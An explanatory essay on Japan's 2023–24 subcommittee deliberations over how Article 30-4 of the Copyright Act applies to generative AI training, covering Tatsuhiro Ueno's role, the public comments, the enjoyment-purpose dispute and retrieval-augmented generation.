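# Tatsuhiro Ueno and Japan's 2023–24 deliberations on generative AI and copyright

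## Article 30-4, the subcommittee and Ueno's starting position

In March 2024, the Legal Subcommittee of the Copyright Subdivision of Japan's Cultural Council published *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), known in English as "General Understanding on AI and Copyright". The document explains how Japan's existing Copyright Act applies to generative AI. The Subcommittee is a group of legal experts under the Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government office responsible for copyright. Much of the dispute concerned Article 30-4 of the Act, which lets people use a work without permission when they do not mean to enjoy what it expresses, and which covers most AI training. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a professor of copyright law at Waseda University, sat on the Subcommittee and argued for a broad reading of that exception. He later gave his own account of the deliberations in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright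 in Japan* (2024).

### Why training needs an exception

Japanese copyright covers specific acts, such as copying a work or transmitting it to the public. The Subcommittee notes that viewing and memorising are not among them, so nobody needs permission to read a novel or remember it. A developer who wants to train a model on the novel, however, generally has to copy it first. Ueno explains that putting a work into a computer is legally reproduction if it produces a physical replica, so a company can infringe copyright even if it keeps the copy in-house. In the opening chapter of *AI and Copyright* (Keisō Shobō, 2024), which he edited with the copyright scholar Koji Okumura, he specifies that storing data on a hard disk is copying, while storing it transiently in working memory is not. Developers make copies when they gather and clean training data, and may make more during training.

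A developer could avoid the problem by using only material that nobody owns, or by asking every owner. Ueno's chapter covers both routes. He doubts that asking gets a developer very far, because training tends to work best on large bodies of data taken in wholesale. (That is an argument from convenience, and a publisher could fairly answer that the cost of licences is the developer's problem. The legal justification for the exception is a different one.)

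Copyright protects the concrete, creative form of a work but not the ideas, theories or style behind it. The Subcommittee gives the usual reasons, that ownership of ideas would restrict other people's speech and scholarship and that free ideas lead to more works. So if a model generates pictures in a painter's style that contain nothing particular from any one painting, the pictures contain nothing of the painter's that copyright protects. But the developer copied whole paintings, including their expression, to build the model, and Article 30-4 deals with this copying. The line between style and expression is also not always easy to find. Keiko Momii, head of the agency's copyright division, told the Study Group on Intellectual Property Rights in the AI Era (2024), a Cabinet Office panel, that calling a similarity "style" does not excuse an output that shares creative expression with an earlier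 work.

### What Article 30-4 allows

The main clause lets anyone exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary", as long as the purpose is not for the user or anyone else to enjoy the thoughts and feelings the work conveys. To decide what counts as enjoyment, the Subcommittee asks whether the act is meant to satisfy someone's intellectual or emotional wants through watching, reading or hearing the work. It considers outward circumstances as well as what the user claims. In its standard examples, none of which involve AI, an engineer who takes a program apart to see how it works is not enjoying it in this sense, and neither is a manufacturer who copies paintings to test a printer or to develop a *washi* paper suited to reproductions.

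The Act then lists typical non-enjoyment uses. The one relevant to AI is information analysis, which means extracting the language, sounds, images or other elements from a large number of works or other bulk data, and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing them. Lawyers elsewhere usually call this text and data mining. The Subcommittee treats AI training as information analysis and therefore as a non-enjoyment use, but the exception does not apply if the developer also has an enjoyment purpose.

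The final element is the proviso, under which the exception does not apply where the use "would unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the nature and purpose of the work and how it is used. In the agency's standing example, a database is on sale for information analysis, and a developer who copies it for that purpose instead of buying it cannot rely on Article 30-4. Nobody disputes this case, according to Ueno, but there is disagreement about how far the proviso extends beyond it.

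### From the 2009 exception to the 2018 amendment

Japan adopted its first exception for information analysis in 2009, as Article 47-7 of the Act. According to Ueno, no other country had one at the time. The article covered recording and adapting works for analysis by computer, and its proviso excluded only databases compiled for people who carry out such analysis. In 2018 the Diet, Japan's parliament, replaced it with a provision that also covered other acts, such as transmitting works or handing over copies, and analysis without a computer. The new provision's proviso was worded in general terms, which gave copyright owners broader protection, at least on paper.

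The amendment belonged to a wider reform. In April 2017 the Copyright Subdivision decided against a single open-ended clause like American fair use, under which courts weigh each unlicensed use on its own facts. It proposed instead, as the Subcommittee recounts, to sort uses into "layers" by their likely harm to owners and to draft more loosely where the harm was smaller:

- **Layer 1:** uses that are not what a work is for and that normally do its owner no harm. These got the most flexible wording, and Article 30-4 is one of the results.
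- **Layer 2:** uses that are likewise not what a work is for, but that may do the owner slight harm. Article 47-5 belongs here. It permits minor uses, such as short excerpts, alongside search results or the results of computer analysis.
- **Layer 3:** uses that the state wants to encourage for reasons of public policy. Here the legislature was to fix the scope of each exception separately.

The Diet passed the amendment on 18 May 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019. AI was part of the case for it from the start. In March 2017 a government expert committee recommended that the redesign of copyright exceptions cover the sharing of training data between parties, and the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters linked the amendment to that recommendation in *On AI-Generated Works and Copyright* (2023). The Subcommittee adds that AI capable of generating works already existed in 2018.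 This only somewhat weakens the complaint that lawmakers could not have had such systems in mind, because the evidence it cites is a 2016 government programme that described AI creations as just beginning to appear, which is far from services used by the general public.

The agency's rationale for freeing non-enjoyment uses is about paying audiences. Owners earn from people who pay to satisfy some intellectual or emotional want by reading, watching or listening. Someone who copies a work with no such aim, the Subcommittee reasons, does not cost the owner a chance to collect that payment, and so normally leaves the interests that copyright protects intact. The same reasoning made it sceptical of a compensation scheme for training within copyright law, since there would be no protected loss to compensate. (It did want to see more payment to creators through the market.)

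The rationale for the main clause of Article 30-4 assumes that the relevant loss is the loss of an audience for the copied work. An illustrator may lose commissions to a model trained on her pictures, even if no one ever looked at the training copies. The rationale doesn't cover that loss, so the law can recognise it only through the proviso, if at all. This is one reason the proviso became so contentious.

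### Seven meetings and a non-binding text

In its annual intellectual property programme of June 2023, the government called for clearer views on generative AI and copyright, including the meaning of the proviso. The Subcommittee took up the question. Its thirteen members were eight academics, four practising lawyers and a judge of the Tokyo District Court. Creators, AI companies and users took part through hearings.

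The Subcommittee first met on 26 July 2023. It heard from outside experts at its meetings of 5 September and 16 October, and members saw an outline on 20 November. In an 11 December report on the state of the Subcommittee's discussions, the Agency for Cultural Affairs (2023) still listed unsettled questions, including when an enjoyment purpose exists alongside analysis and whether copying pirated works for training triggers the proviso. The first full draft followed on 20 December.

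From then on members also submitted written opinions, on one revised version between 27 December and 4 January and on another on 16 and 17 January. The sixth meeting took place between these two rounds, on 15 January. Ueno used both the meetings and the written rounds to press for changes of wording. The public comment period ran from 23 January to 12 February and drew nearly 25,000 comments. At the seventh and last meeting, on 29 February 2024, the subcommittee left the remaining edits to the chair. The final text is dated 15 March. SOFTIC (2024), a Japanese software information centre, reported that it went to the Copyright Subdivision on 19 March and to the full Cultural Council on 27 March. The agency described the text as a refinement of how to read existing law.

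The version of the General Understanding put to the members on 29 February still had "draft" in its title. In his slides *生成ＡＩと情報解析規定* ("Generative AI and the Information Analysis Provision"), Ueno listed the outcome of that meeting as approval of a "General Understanding (draft?)", with a second question mark after "approval". The published title omits "draft", but the Subcommittee states on the cover page that the text has no binding force, gives the Subcommittee's view as of the date of publication, and makes no definitive legal assessment of any particular AI system.

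Copyright law governs rights between private parties, so courts decide each case on its facts and no ministry enforces the law by setting standards. In March 2024 there was hardly any Japanese case law on generative AI. The General Understanding is therefore best read as informed advice about what a court would probably hold, and a judge could disagree with any part of it. The Subcommittee undertook to revisit it as cases accumulate and as technology and foreign law develop.

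The agency does not appear to have revised the General Understanding since. Its *Checklist & Guidance on AI and Copyright* (2024), published on 31 July, builds on the text with practical steps for developers, users and owners. The agency's notices for its copyright policy subcommittee meetings on 27 August and 9 November 2026 list hearings on piracy but no revision of the General Understanding. Tech Jacks Solutions did claim an update in May, in *Japan Copyright Agency Updates AI Guidance* (2026), reporting that the agency had confirmed the training exception and signalled closer scrutiny of outputs that replace a particular creator. But Tech Jacks Solutions relied on an analysis by the International Bar Association and acknowledged that it had not checked the agency's own document, so its report may simply be a loose description of the 2024 text.

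### Ueno and the "machine-learning paradise"

Ueno also belonged to the Cabinet Office panel at which Momii spoke. The panel is easy to confuse with the Subcommittee because both published non-binding texts on AI in the spring of 2024. It first met on 4 October 2023, with Ueno absent, and left the Cultural Council to examine copyright. The panel focused on other intellectual property rights, technical safeguards, payment to creators and inventions made with AI. It published its *Interim Report* (2024) in May, and in August 2026 it was working on a voluntary code for generative AI on transparency and intellectual property protection.

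Ueno starts from the view that little of this is new. In *AI and Copyright* he recalls that a government committee considered works created by computers as early as 1972, and that another, set up in 1985, spent nearly eight years on that subject alone. He finds both the hopes and the fears around generative AI somewhat excessive. Since 2016 he has promoted the idea that Japan's copyright exception makes it a "Paradise for Machine learning".

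The claim is a comparative one. Other jurisdictions have adopted exceptions for information analysis since 2014, mostly with conditions that Japan does not impose. Ueno's slides compare them as they stood in early 2024:

| | UK | EU directive | Switzerland | Singapore | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial analysis | No | Yes, unless the owner opts out | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no opt-out |
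| Acts other than copying | No | No | No | Only for verification or joint research | Yes |
| Content without lawful access | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on contract terms that override the exception | Yes | For academic research only | No | Yes | No |

The difference in commercial use probably matters most. On this comparison, a British company could not rely on the UK exception to train a product for sale, and a European one had to respect copyright owners' opt-outs. In Japan, owners could not opt out, and developers did not need lawful access to the copy. Japan gives developers less protection on contracts, as the last row shows. It has no rule that voids contract terms forbidding analysis, so a developer who has accepted such a term may still be bound by it.

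The "paradise" has other limits. Ueno warns that rigorous comparison is not straightforward, and his table leaves out the United States, which has no specific provision and relies on fair use. Japanese law also has to apply, and the Subcommittee counts it as one factor in favour of applying it if the program that collects the training data runs on a server in Japan. At the Cabinet Office panel's first meeting, a member from the games industry said that companies were fairly comfortable with the Japanese rules but worried about whether games made under them would also be safe in the EU and the United States.

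Ueno's best argument is that Article 30-4 gave away nothing that belonged to copyright owners, which answers the obvious complaint that Japan has been generous with other people's property. His slides place the article closer to the view that copyright never properly extended to information analysis, because it concerns works as things that people read, watch and hear. Allowing such analysis freely could also be defended because it promotes innovation or because researchers have a right to do research, but on either ground owners would be giving something up for a larger good. Ueno compares trade mark law, under which displaying a registered mark without using it to indicate the origin of goods is not infringement. He also quotes the legal scholar Takeshi Maeda, for whom the enjoyment test arguably protects owners as much as they need, and more aptly than foreign tests based on whether a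 use is commercial or for research. This view has some force, since Article 30-4 does not help a charity that copies novels for people to read, however good its cause.

The argument depends on the premise that human enjoyment marks the natural boundary of copyright. In the conclusion to his slides, Ueno calls it a long-term issue whether this boundary is self-evident and whether changing times and technology might move it.

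He is firmer about the need to judge training and output separately. In the business daily *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* (the Nikkei) on 26 February 2024, three days before the Subcommittee's last meeting, and again in a later account, he argued that the "paradise" covers only training and does not excuse infringement in a model's output. The ordinary rules apply to output. A copyright owner has a claim if the output shares original expression with the earlier work (similarity) and whoever made it drew on that work (dependence), but a shared style is not enough. In his slides, he proposes keeping training free and developing techniques to stop models from producing unlawful or harmful material.

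On this approach, copyright applies where the owner could lose an audience. Illustrators lose no readers when a developer copies a million drawings and the model never reproduces one, but a manga artist may well lose readers if the model outputs a recognisable page of their work. Training and output cannot be separated completely, however, because Article 30-4 depends on the developer's purpose at the time of copying, and a developer may copy a work precisely so that the model will reproduce it.

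## What creators, publishers and developers said in the public comments

In the public consultation of early 2024, the Agency for Cultural Affairs received 24,938 opinions on the Subcommittee's 37-page draft. Individuals sent more than 99% of them, and organisations sent the other 73.

The agency answered in a long table of "main opinions". Each row contains a condensed opinion, the name of the organisation behind it or the word "individual", and a reply from the agency's staff. The agency warned that the table was not exhaustive and said it would publish the original submissions once it had masked personal details. Because the staff merged similar opinions, a row marked "individual" may represent one letter or several thousand, so the table is good evidence of which arguments people made but not of how many people made them.

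The staff also reused their replies. One commenter found the draft biased towards AI users, and another wanted unlicensed training to count as infringement. The staff told both that the draft also explains when a user needs the copyright owner's permission.

### The creators' case

Most of what individuals wrote about training concerned consent. They wanted developers to ask first, and some wanted the law to treat training without permission as infringement. One commenter wrote that many people dislike the idea of AI training on their work, and that the law gives them no sure way to prevent it once the work is public. The commenter argued that artists would then hesitate to publish, and the exception would defeat the Copyright Act's aim of developing culture. The Nippon Anime & Film Culture Association (NAFCA) similarly argued that creators may not want to make another work if their refusal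 has no effect. It also objected to limiting individuals' rights in the name of the general good when particular companies take the profit.

The agency replied that an owner's objection does not by itself exclude a work from the exception, although owners may block crawlers by technical means. Another commenter had already objected to this, asking why creators should have to defend themselves.

Creators argued that a drawing style reflects its maker's experience and ideas, that viewers can tell whose it is, and that it therefore has economic and personal value. They asked for some legal protection of style, and one added that imitation by a machine should be judged differently from imitation by a person. The agency answered that courts separate ideas from expression case by case, which accurately describes existing law, but these commenters were asking to change it.

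Commenters repeatedly raised the loss of work, writing that AI already competes with creators in the market and takes income from them. One warned that "Cool Japan", the government's promotion of Japanese popular culture, depends on the people who would lose their jobs. The agency said it hoped that creators and AI companies would create together, and noted that the technology depends on people continuing to do creative work. It did not say what should happen to illustrators who lose commissions in the meantime.

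Another individual asked the agency to reconsider whether copying works to build generative AI belongs in Layer 1, which covers uses that normally do not harm copyright owners. The agency replied by repeating its 2018 rationale about paying audiences, which does not address the loss of future work that most of these commenters feared.

The Tohoku chapter of the International Game Developers Association wrote that free training saves the model's developer money, but a studio that uses the model then has the very heavy burden of checking every output for resemblance to existing works. It preferred to make permission easier to obtain, with licences that covered both training and the use of outputs. The agency replied that models do not always reproduce expression from their training data, so permission for training and permission for output are separate questions. That is legally correct, but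 the agency did not address the chapter's point about costs.

### Newspapers, music and performers

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association called AI companies' unlicensed use of news unacceptable free-riding. It was not persuaded that the draft would hold back Japanese AI, arguing that developers at home and abroad could get permission, pay, and use the works openly. The agency agreed that more money should reach creators through the market, but considered this a question that went beyond copyright law. The association was not against the draft as a whole, and credited it with putting some check on the collection of articles from newspapers' sites.

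Book and magazine publishers did not want the law to give convenience too much weight. They also asked for measures, including legislation, to stop developers from knowingly training on pirated copies. The medical publisher Igaku-Shoin thought training on so many works would inevitably lead to some infringement, and it asked for a simple legal mechanism to help copyright owners detect it.

A council of Japanese music organisations complained that copyright owners had no say, and asked that they be given a choice, at least where the AI was commercial. CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, argued that the Japanese exception "probably does not adhere" to the three-step test of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Under that test, a country may allow unlicensed copying only in certain special cases, and only if the copying does not conflict with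 the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. CISAC wanted commercial data mining to require both permission and fair payment.

The agency replied that Japan's exceptions comply with the test, but did not explain why. It could have argued that the proviso to Article 30-4 closely matches the test's last condition. The strength of that argument would depend on how broadly courts read the proviso, and the agency would still need to show that the exceptions meet the other two conditions. A group of Japanese developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) drew the opposite lesson from foreign law. They said other countries were moving towards the Japanese approach, and warned against copying rules that those countries might soon abandon.

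Performers also complained that the draft left them out. NAFCA found it very regrettable that the text did not mention voices, although a member had raised them at the Subcommittee's fourth meeting. A voice as such has no copyright, but NAFCA wanted the document to note that imitating one can infringe the right of publicity, which protects the commercial value of a person's identity. Article 102 of the Act also applies Article 30-4 to performers' rights. A performers' rights centre called this awkward because it is unclear what using a performance without an enjoyment purpose would mean. The agency said that the Subcommittee had concentrated on the economic rights in works, and left performers' rights, including those in actors' voices, for further discussion.

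### "Too far": developers and scholars

The companies and researchers who build AI thought the draft gave copyright owners too much. The Japan Deep Learning Association, Google, SoftBank, the AI company Preferred Networks and a national research institute were among those who said it went too far into disputed or purely hypothetical cases. They expected owners to interpret the text too broadly and developers to become fearful. The Deep Learning Association said the draft could also harm research unrelated to generative AI, such as the study of language on the web.

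A group of scholars made the most careful version of this complaint. They accepted that it was useful for the Subcommittee to sort out the issues, but argued that flexible provisions like Article 30-4 leave many uses with some risk of infringement, and that courts should decide whether those uses infringe on the facts of a real dispute. They warned that people may drop lawful projects when a public body points to possible infringement in advance, under a law that carries criminal penalties. Their example was a passage about inferring from blocked crawlers that a website's owner intends to sell a database.

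Eleven people signed, the best known of whom is Nobuhiro Nakayama, professor emeritus at the University of Tokyo. The others were Toshiya Kaneko, Takakura and Maruhashi (Meiji); Takeshi Maeda, whom Ueno quotes on the enjoyment test, and Kinoshita (Kobe); Kojima (Kyushu); Sakai (Tokyo); Sase (Gakushuin); Tanaka (Yokohama College of Commerce); and Tanikawa (Kwansei Gakuin). They asked for a prominent statement that the document was neither binding nor an officially approved interpretation.

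The agency defended the draft by saying that there was hardly any case law and that people on all sides were already worried. It said they needed help judging their legal risk or enforcing their rights before more case law developed. It attributed any chilling effect to misunderstanding and promised to publicise the text clearly. This last argument is weak, because a developer who understands that a passage is only an opinion may still avoid whatever the passage warns about, especially if its lawyers expect a judge to read the same document.

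BSA (2024), which represents business software companies including Microsoft, Adobe and IBM, complained that the draft mixed up training and output. It argued that a model's output should not decide whether its training was lawful, because users write the prompts and the company that trained the model may already have passed it on to another firm. JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, objected that developers cannot know how much demand a particular artist has, so they could not foresee liability based on the loss of that demand. Some Subcommittee members had raised the possibility of such liability.

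Industry was divided, though. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business group, praised the draft as extremely useful for companies. It also wanted the government to help build a market in licences for training data, arguing that good models need a steady supply of good human work. Preferred Networks appears in the agency's table both among those who welcomed the draft and among those who thought it went too far. INFOSTA (2024), an information-science association with both users and owners among its members, asked owners to cooperate with the collection of training data.

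### The quarrel over process

Creators said the debate was rushed and asked for seats on the panel. The AI side also felt excluded. The Deep Learning Association and Google said a small group of members with similar backgrounds had worked for about half a year without holding hearings on how developers build models. The agency told the creators that the Subcommittee had heard from interested parties and would consider the public comments. This is true, but the people who testified did not decide the wording. An association of performing-arts workers also objected to online meetings and to a draft that did not show which member held which opinion. The agency replied by pointing to the published minutes.

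Some commenters also objected to the length of the consultation. BSA said that less than three weeks was not enough to translate, discuss and answer such a detailed text, and asked for at least four weeks. JEITA added that the last day was a public holiday and that companies had little more than two working weeks. It wanted a second consultation on a finished draft. The agency replied that it had shown a version on 20 December and announced the timetable then. Those who read the text early had more time to prepare, but it was still changing. Google complained that the passage on retrieval-augmented generation, where a model looks up documents before it answers, had changed greatly since the first draft. There was no second consultation, and the Subcommittee held its final meeting 17 days after the comment period closed.

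JASRAC, Japan's main collecting society for music, complained that much of the draft set opposing views side by side, which would do little to make the law more predictable. Google and the AI Governance Association wanted the draft to present opposing views this way more often on disputed points, or to say nothing about those points. The agency told all three that, to keep the text clear, it put the view that seemed to have a majority among the members in the main text and other views in footnotes.

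It did not follow this rule everywhere. The draft's main text also reported the minority opinion that AI output in an artist's style might unreasonably harm the artist if it replaced demand for her work. Google wanted the sentence deleted, and an individual suggested at least moving it to a footnote. The agency defended the sentence as a record of what a certain number of members had said.

### What the comments changed

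The agency revised the draft, mostly by clarifying it. It added a description of the parties involved after the AI Governance Association complained that "AI developer" and "AI service provider" were undefined. It stated the document's purpose more clearly in response to commenters who had called for restraint. It also added a passage on the importance of private rules and guidelines and of a shared understanding of the technology, after SoftBank, Google, BSA and a federation of visual artists asked for continuing dialogue.

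The agency and the economy ministry followed up on that passage by running a network for people on both sides of the dispute. Their May 2025 summary lists NAFCA, the newspaper association, the actors' union, Google and Preferred Networks among the participants.

The scholars got half of what they wanted, a disclaimer on the cover of the final text in which the Subcommittee states that the document is not binding. The Subcommittee did not add that its interpretation lacks official approval.

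Comments from individuals led to fewer changes. In its replies on general matters, the technology and training, the agency credits them with only one addition. Some had written that generative AI in effect cuts and pastes its training data, and the agency added an explanation of why it generally does not. It did not change the basic position on training without consent, and it promised only further study to those who wanted new legislation. It also declined Google's request to delete the passages on databases, retrieval and pirated copies.

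### From the transparency demand to the 2026 code

Music publishers, the council of music organisations and CISAC had also asked for a duty of transparency, and individuals wanted developers to show that their training data was lawful. The printing industry's federation pointed out that AI users who did not know what a model was trained on would have to check its output against practically every work in the world. The agency agreed that transparency would lower users' legal risk, but considered the issue broader than copyright and referred the demand to the AI Guidelines for Business, which two other ministries were then drafting.

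The same disagreement arose again in December 2025, when the government consulted on a further set of AI guidelines, this time for seven days. According to the government's summary of the 377 comments, some respondents called for effective protection of intellectual property, including transparency about training data. Others warned that tracing the owners of so much data would hamper innovation, and wanted to leave the matter to companies.

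In August 2026 the government adopted a non-binding "Principles Code" for providers of generative AI. Amber V (2026) reports in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that the code asks providers to publish information about their training processes, the types of data they used and how they collected it. The code also covers foreign companies that offer services in Japan. According to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, the draft also asked providers to describe their crawlers in general terms and to avoid collecting data from pirate sites.

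Copyright owners and users can also ask, under certain conditions, whether particular works were in the training data. Japan Today gives the example of an owner who starts preparing a lawsuit after finding AI-generated material online that resembles her work. The answer could matter in court because she has to show dependence to prove infringement. According to the Subcommittee's 2024 draft, a court would normally presume dependence if the model had trained on her work and produced something similar.

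A provider may still decline to reveal trade secrets or security-related information. BSA was concerned about such information in 2024, when it accepted that a summary of data sources might sometimes be appropriate but opposed detailed disclosure. A company that does not comply faces no penalty but is expected to explain why. The government planned to publish a list of companies that comply, with links to their disclosures, once the scheme started in the autumn. Amber V found many Japanese users pleased with the effort but doubtful that large foreign companies would comply.

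The code is weaker than the duty the music organisations had asked for. It may help an owner find out what happened to her work, but only after training, and it gives her no right to refuse.

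## When training also has an "enjoyment" purpose

A developer who copies works to train a model may want the model to reproduce them as well as analyse them. The Subcommittee concluded that Article 30-4 does not cover the copying in that case. Its critics respond that training is information analysis, which the Act lists as a non-enjoyment use, so it should not matter what else the developer wants the model to do.

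### One enjoyment purpose is enough

The Subcommittee reasons that one act of copying can have several purposes, and that the exception does not apply if any of them is enjoyment, even if the main purpose is analysis.

The enjoyment has to concern the copied work. A company that trains an image model presumably hopes that customers will enjoy the results, but that hope doesn't disqualify it from the exception, because customers would be enjoying new pictures rather than the ones in the training data. A court would ask what the developer wanted when it made the copies. Later output can be evidence of that purpose but cannot change it.

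The Subcommittee's main example is additional training, where a developer trains an existing model further, intending it to output all or part of the original expression in the training data. One way to do this is to overfit the model deliberately, fitting it so closely to its training data that it tends to repeat that data. Engineers usually try to avoid overfitting, so a developer who does it on purpose probably wants the repetition.

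A developer who loses the exception infringes copyright by copying works, unless they have permission or another exception applies. The copyright owner can seek an injunction, and also damages if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. Intentional infringement can also lead to criminal penalties. The Subcommittee does not expect courts to generally order developers to destroy trained models, because a model is usually not a copy of the works and can generate things unlike them. But a court might treat a model as a copy, and order its destruction, if the model is highly likely to output something similar to its training data. The Subcommittee thinks models trained with an enjoyment purpose could often meet this condition.

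### Thirty pictures by one illustrator

Suppose a company further trains an existing image model on thirty pictures by one illustrator, without asking her. Techniques such as LoRA, which adapts a model using a small dataset, make this practical, and the pictures then strongly influence the model's output. The company copies the pictures when it collects and prepares them, and perhaps again when it feeds them into the training program. Whether it needed her permission depends first on why it made those copies.

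If the company wants the model to redraw her pictures, or recognisable parts of them, it has an enjoyment purpose and cannot use Article 30-4. If it wants new pictures with her kind of colouring and line, it is imitating a style, which copyright leaves free. The exception then still covers the copying, unless the proviso withdraws it. (Thirty pictures may be too few to count as the bulk data that information analysis requires, but the general words of Article 30-4 would cover the copying anyway if the company had no enjoyment purpose.)

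A company may also have no intention of reproducing anything, yet choose a method it expects to give results very close to the originals. The Subcommittee says a court would have to decide, on the facts of each case, whether the company's purpose was to produce output in which people could directly perceive the original expression of the pictures.

The wording of this test changed during the deliberations. The outline shown to members in November 2023 and attached to the agency's December report referred to training intended to output the training data "as is", and to output strongly influenced by "the training data". In both places, the final text refers instead to the original expression in the works. The new wording is stricter on developers in one respect, since reproducing part of a work is enough, but it also makes clear that stylistic influence does not count.

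Style and expression can be hard to separate in a small body of work. The Subcommittee points out that a few works by one creator may share original expression as well as a style. It gives no example, but suppose that all thirty pictures show the same girl, with the same face, hair and costume. They then share a particular drawn figure as well as a way of drawing. A company that says it only wanted the model to learn what the pictures had in common may be admitting that it wanted the model to learn original expression.

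Many illustrators had asked the agency to protect style. The Subcommittee did not, but its reasoning may help some of them, because part of what an illustrator calls her style may be expression that the law already protects. She would still have to show that the company that trained the model aimed to output that expression. If the company advertised the model as a way to draw her heroine, it would have trouble arguing that it aimed to reproduce only her palette.

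The result may be different for a hobbyist. Article 30 of the Act lets people copy works for private use, at home or in a similarly small circle, and the Subcommittee thinks this can include collecting works to train a model. A fan could copy the same thirty pictures for her own use whether or not she wanted the model to reproduce them. But Article 30 permits only copying, so it would not allow her to give the dataset to other people or put it online.

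### How "frequently" became "remarkably frequently"

Developers rarely say they intend to reproduce someone's work, so copyright owners will often have to infer the purpose from the model's output. The Subcommittee's final text says that if a model sometimes outputs original expression from its training data, this alone does not ordinarily show that the developer had an enjoyment purpose during training. But if such matches occur "remarkably frequently", that may be one factor pointing to an enjoyment purpose.

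The November outline contained no such test. It included the question of whether similar output should leave the exception intact, and it mentioned the frequency of infringing output only when discussing who should be liable for it. By Ueno's account, the draft of 20 December 2023 treated frequent matches as evidence of purpose, but without the word "remarkably". He objected in a written opinion on 2 January 2024 that businesses might have to assume they could not use Article 30-4 unless they took steps to prevent at least "frequent occurrences". He reports that "remarkably" was added as a result.

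The wording appears in the final text, but the evidence for Ueno's part in it is his own account, in a footnote to his article. The objection makes sense. A developer that had copied works only for analysis might later find that its model often repeated them. Under the December wording, as Ueno describes it, the developer would have had reason to add filters just to prevent anyone from using those results to question its original purpose.

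The word "remarkably" gives developers more leeway, but the Subcommittee sets no figure, so a developer who finds a match in one output out of fifty cannot tell whether that is remarkably frequent. Ueno concludes that frequent matches do not by themselves establish an enjoyment purpose. This is a fair reading, since the Subcommittee treats even remarkably frequent matches as only one factor.

Two footnotes in the General Understanding may matter as much to developers as the adverb. Under one, matches that arise because users deliberately prompted the model to imitate existing works do not count against the developer. The other records an opinion in the Subcommittee that effective technical measures against infringing output could suggest that the developer had no enjoyment purpose, so a cautious developer still has a reason to install filters.

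### The view that analysis is never enjoyment

Critics of the Subcommittee's approach include the copyright scholar Yasuyuki Echi and the former judge Makiko Takabe. According to Ueno, Takabe spoke on the point at the Copyright Subdivision's meeting of 19 March 2024, four days after the date on the final text. The lawyer Gai Matsushita later made the critics' case at length in *機械学習への著作権法 30 条の 4の適用について* ("On Applying Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act to Machine Learning") (2025), which acknowledges that most scholars side with the Subcommittee.

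According to Matsushita, Echi starts from the text of Article 30-4, which permits use in certain listed cases "or in any other case" without an enjoyment purpose. The word "other" suggests that the listed cases, including information analysis, are all non-enjoyment uses. If a developer had to prove that separately, the list would be pointless. Echi also argues that lawmakers wrote the article on the understanding that nobody enjoys a work when a developer feeds it to a machine, and that generating content is a separate process.

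Matsushita also cites a January 2018 government paper, prepared for the legal review of the bill, which explained that machine learning does not normally display works to people. If people do not perceive the works, there can be no enjoyment, so the exception would apply. Matsushita concludes that the question of a coexisting enjoyment purpose should not arise.

Matsushita discusses a counterexample from one of the drafters. A service that scans books for its customers has an enjoyment purpose even if machines do all the scanning, because the customers will read the files. Matsushita replies that training produces only a model, a set of numerical weights that nobody can read as a novel or look at as a picture. Someone, often a different person, still has to use the model to generate anything. This reply is persuasive for ordinary training, but much less so for a deliberately overfitted model.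 The Subcommittee suggests that a court can regard such a model as a copy of the works, which would make it rather like the scanned book.

Ueno answers the critics by pointing to Article 47-5. Since the 2018 amendment, the Act has dealt with information analysis in both Article 30-4 and Article 47-5. The latter permits short excerpts alongside the results, as well as copies made in preparation for showing those excerpts. Ueno therefore finds it understandable that the Subcommittee left cases where a developer intends to output the works to Article 47-5 and kept Article 30-4 for the rest. He does not say that the text requires this, but he accepts a limit on the "paradise" here, although he reads the exception broadly elsewhere.

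Takeshi Maeda, whom Matsushita cites, makes a sharper version of the argument. He argues that lawmakers would not have needed to permit preparatory copies in Article 47-5 if Article 30-4 already covered all copying for analysis. Matsushita answers that Article 47-5 permits these copies only to prepare for displaying results, and that two exceptions can overlap without a problem.

Matsushita also draws his own argument from Article 47-5, which separates the result of an analysis from any excerpt that accompanies it. The result of "information analysis" should therefore contain none of the works' original expression, which leaves nothing to enjoy. But he accepts that a process whose result does reproduce the expression would probably fall outside the definition, so owners could argue that deliberate overfitting is not information analysis at all. He reports that Takabe listed this as one of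 three ways to reach the Subcommittee's conclusion without its reasoning. The other two were to find that the developer had copied more than necessary, or to apply the proviso.

Matsushita's argument about predictability is stronger. Copyright infringement can be a crime, and under the Subcommittee's approach it may be hard to know whether training was lawful without looking at what people later do with the model. He also worries about ordinary systems. A developer who tunes a translation model to produce more polished prose, for example, arguably wants it to output the kind of expression found in its training data. The 2009 exception would have allowed copying for that purpose, and when the Diet replaced the exception, it resolved that uses already permitted should remain so.

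Even so, he concedes that the dispute is largely theoretical and need not change results. Most scholars want owners to have a remedy against a developer who trains a model to reproduce their works. Matsushita agrees that the developer should sometimes be liable, but for the infringing output, not the training. He thinks owners lose nothing by this, but it seems they could. If the training copies infringe, the illustrator can sue over them before the company releases its model. Matsushita's view would require her to wait for infringing output, or at least show that it was likely.

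### Article 47-5 and retrieval-augmented generation

The choice between the two articles matters most for retrieval-augmented generation. A company that answers questions about the news might copy news stories from the web and convert them into vectors, lists of numbers that help a computer find relevant passages. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves those passages and the model uses them to write an answer. In November 2023 the agency was still asking whether Article 30-4 could apply to such systems, or only other provisions such as Article 47-5.

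The Subcommittee ultimately concluded that Article 30-4 can cover the copying if the company builds the database so that answers will convey facts without the articles' original expression. If the company wants the answers to include even part of that expression, Article 30-4 does not apply and the company must rely on Article 47-5 or get permission.

Article 47-5 is much narrower. The company may show only a minor part of a work, judged by factors such as the proportion and amount it uses and how precisely it displays the material. The use must also be incidental to providing a search or analysis result. A service whose main purpose is to provide the original expression does not qualify, even if its excerpts are short. Within these limits, Article 47-5 can also cover the copies the company makes to build the database.

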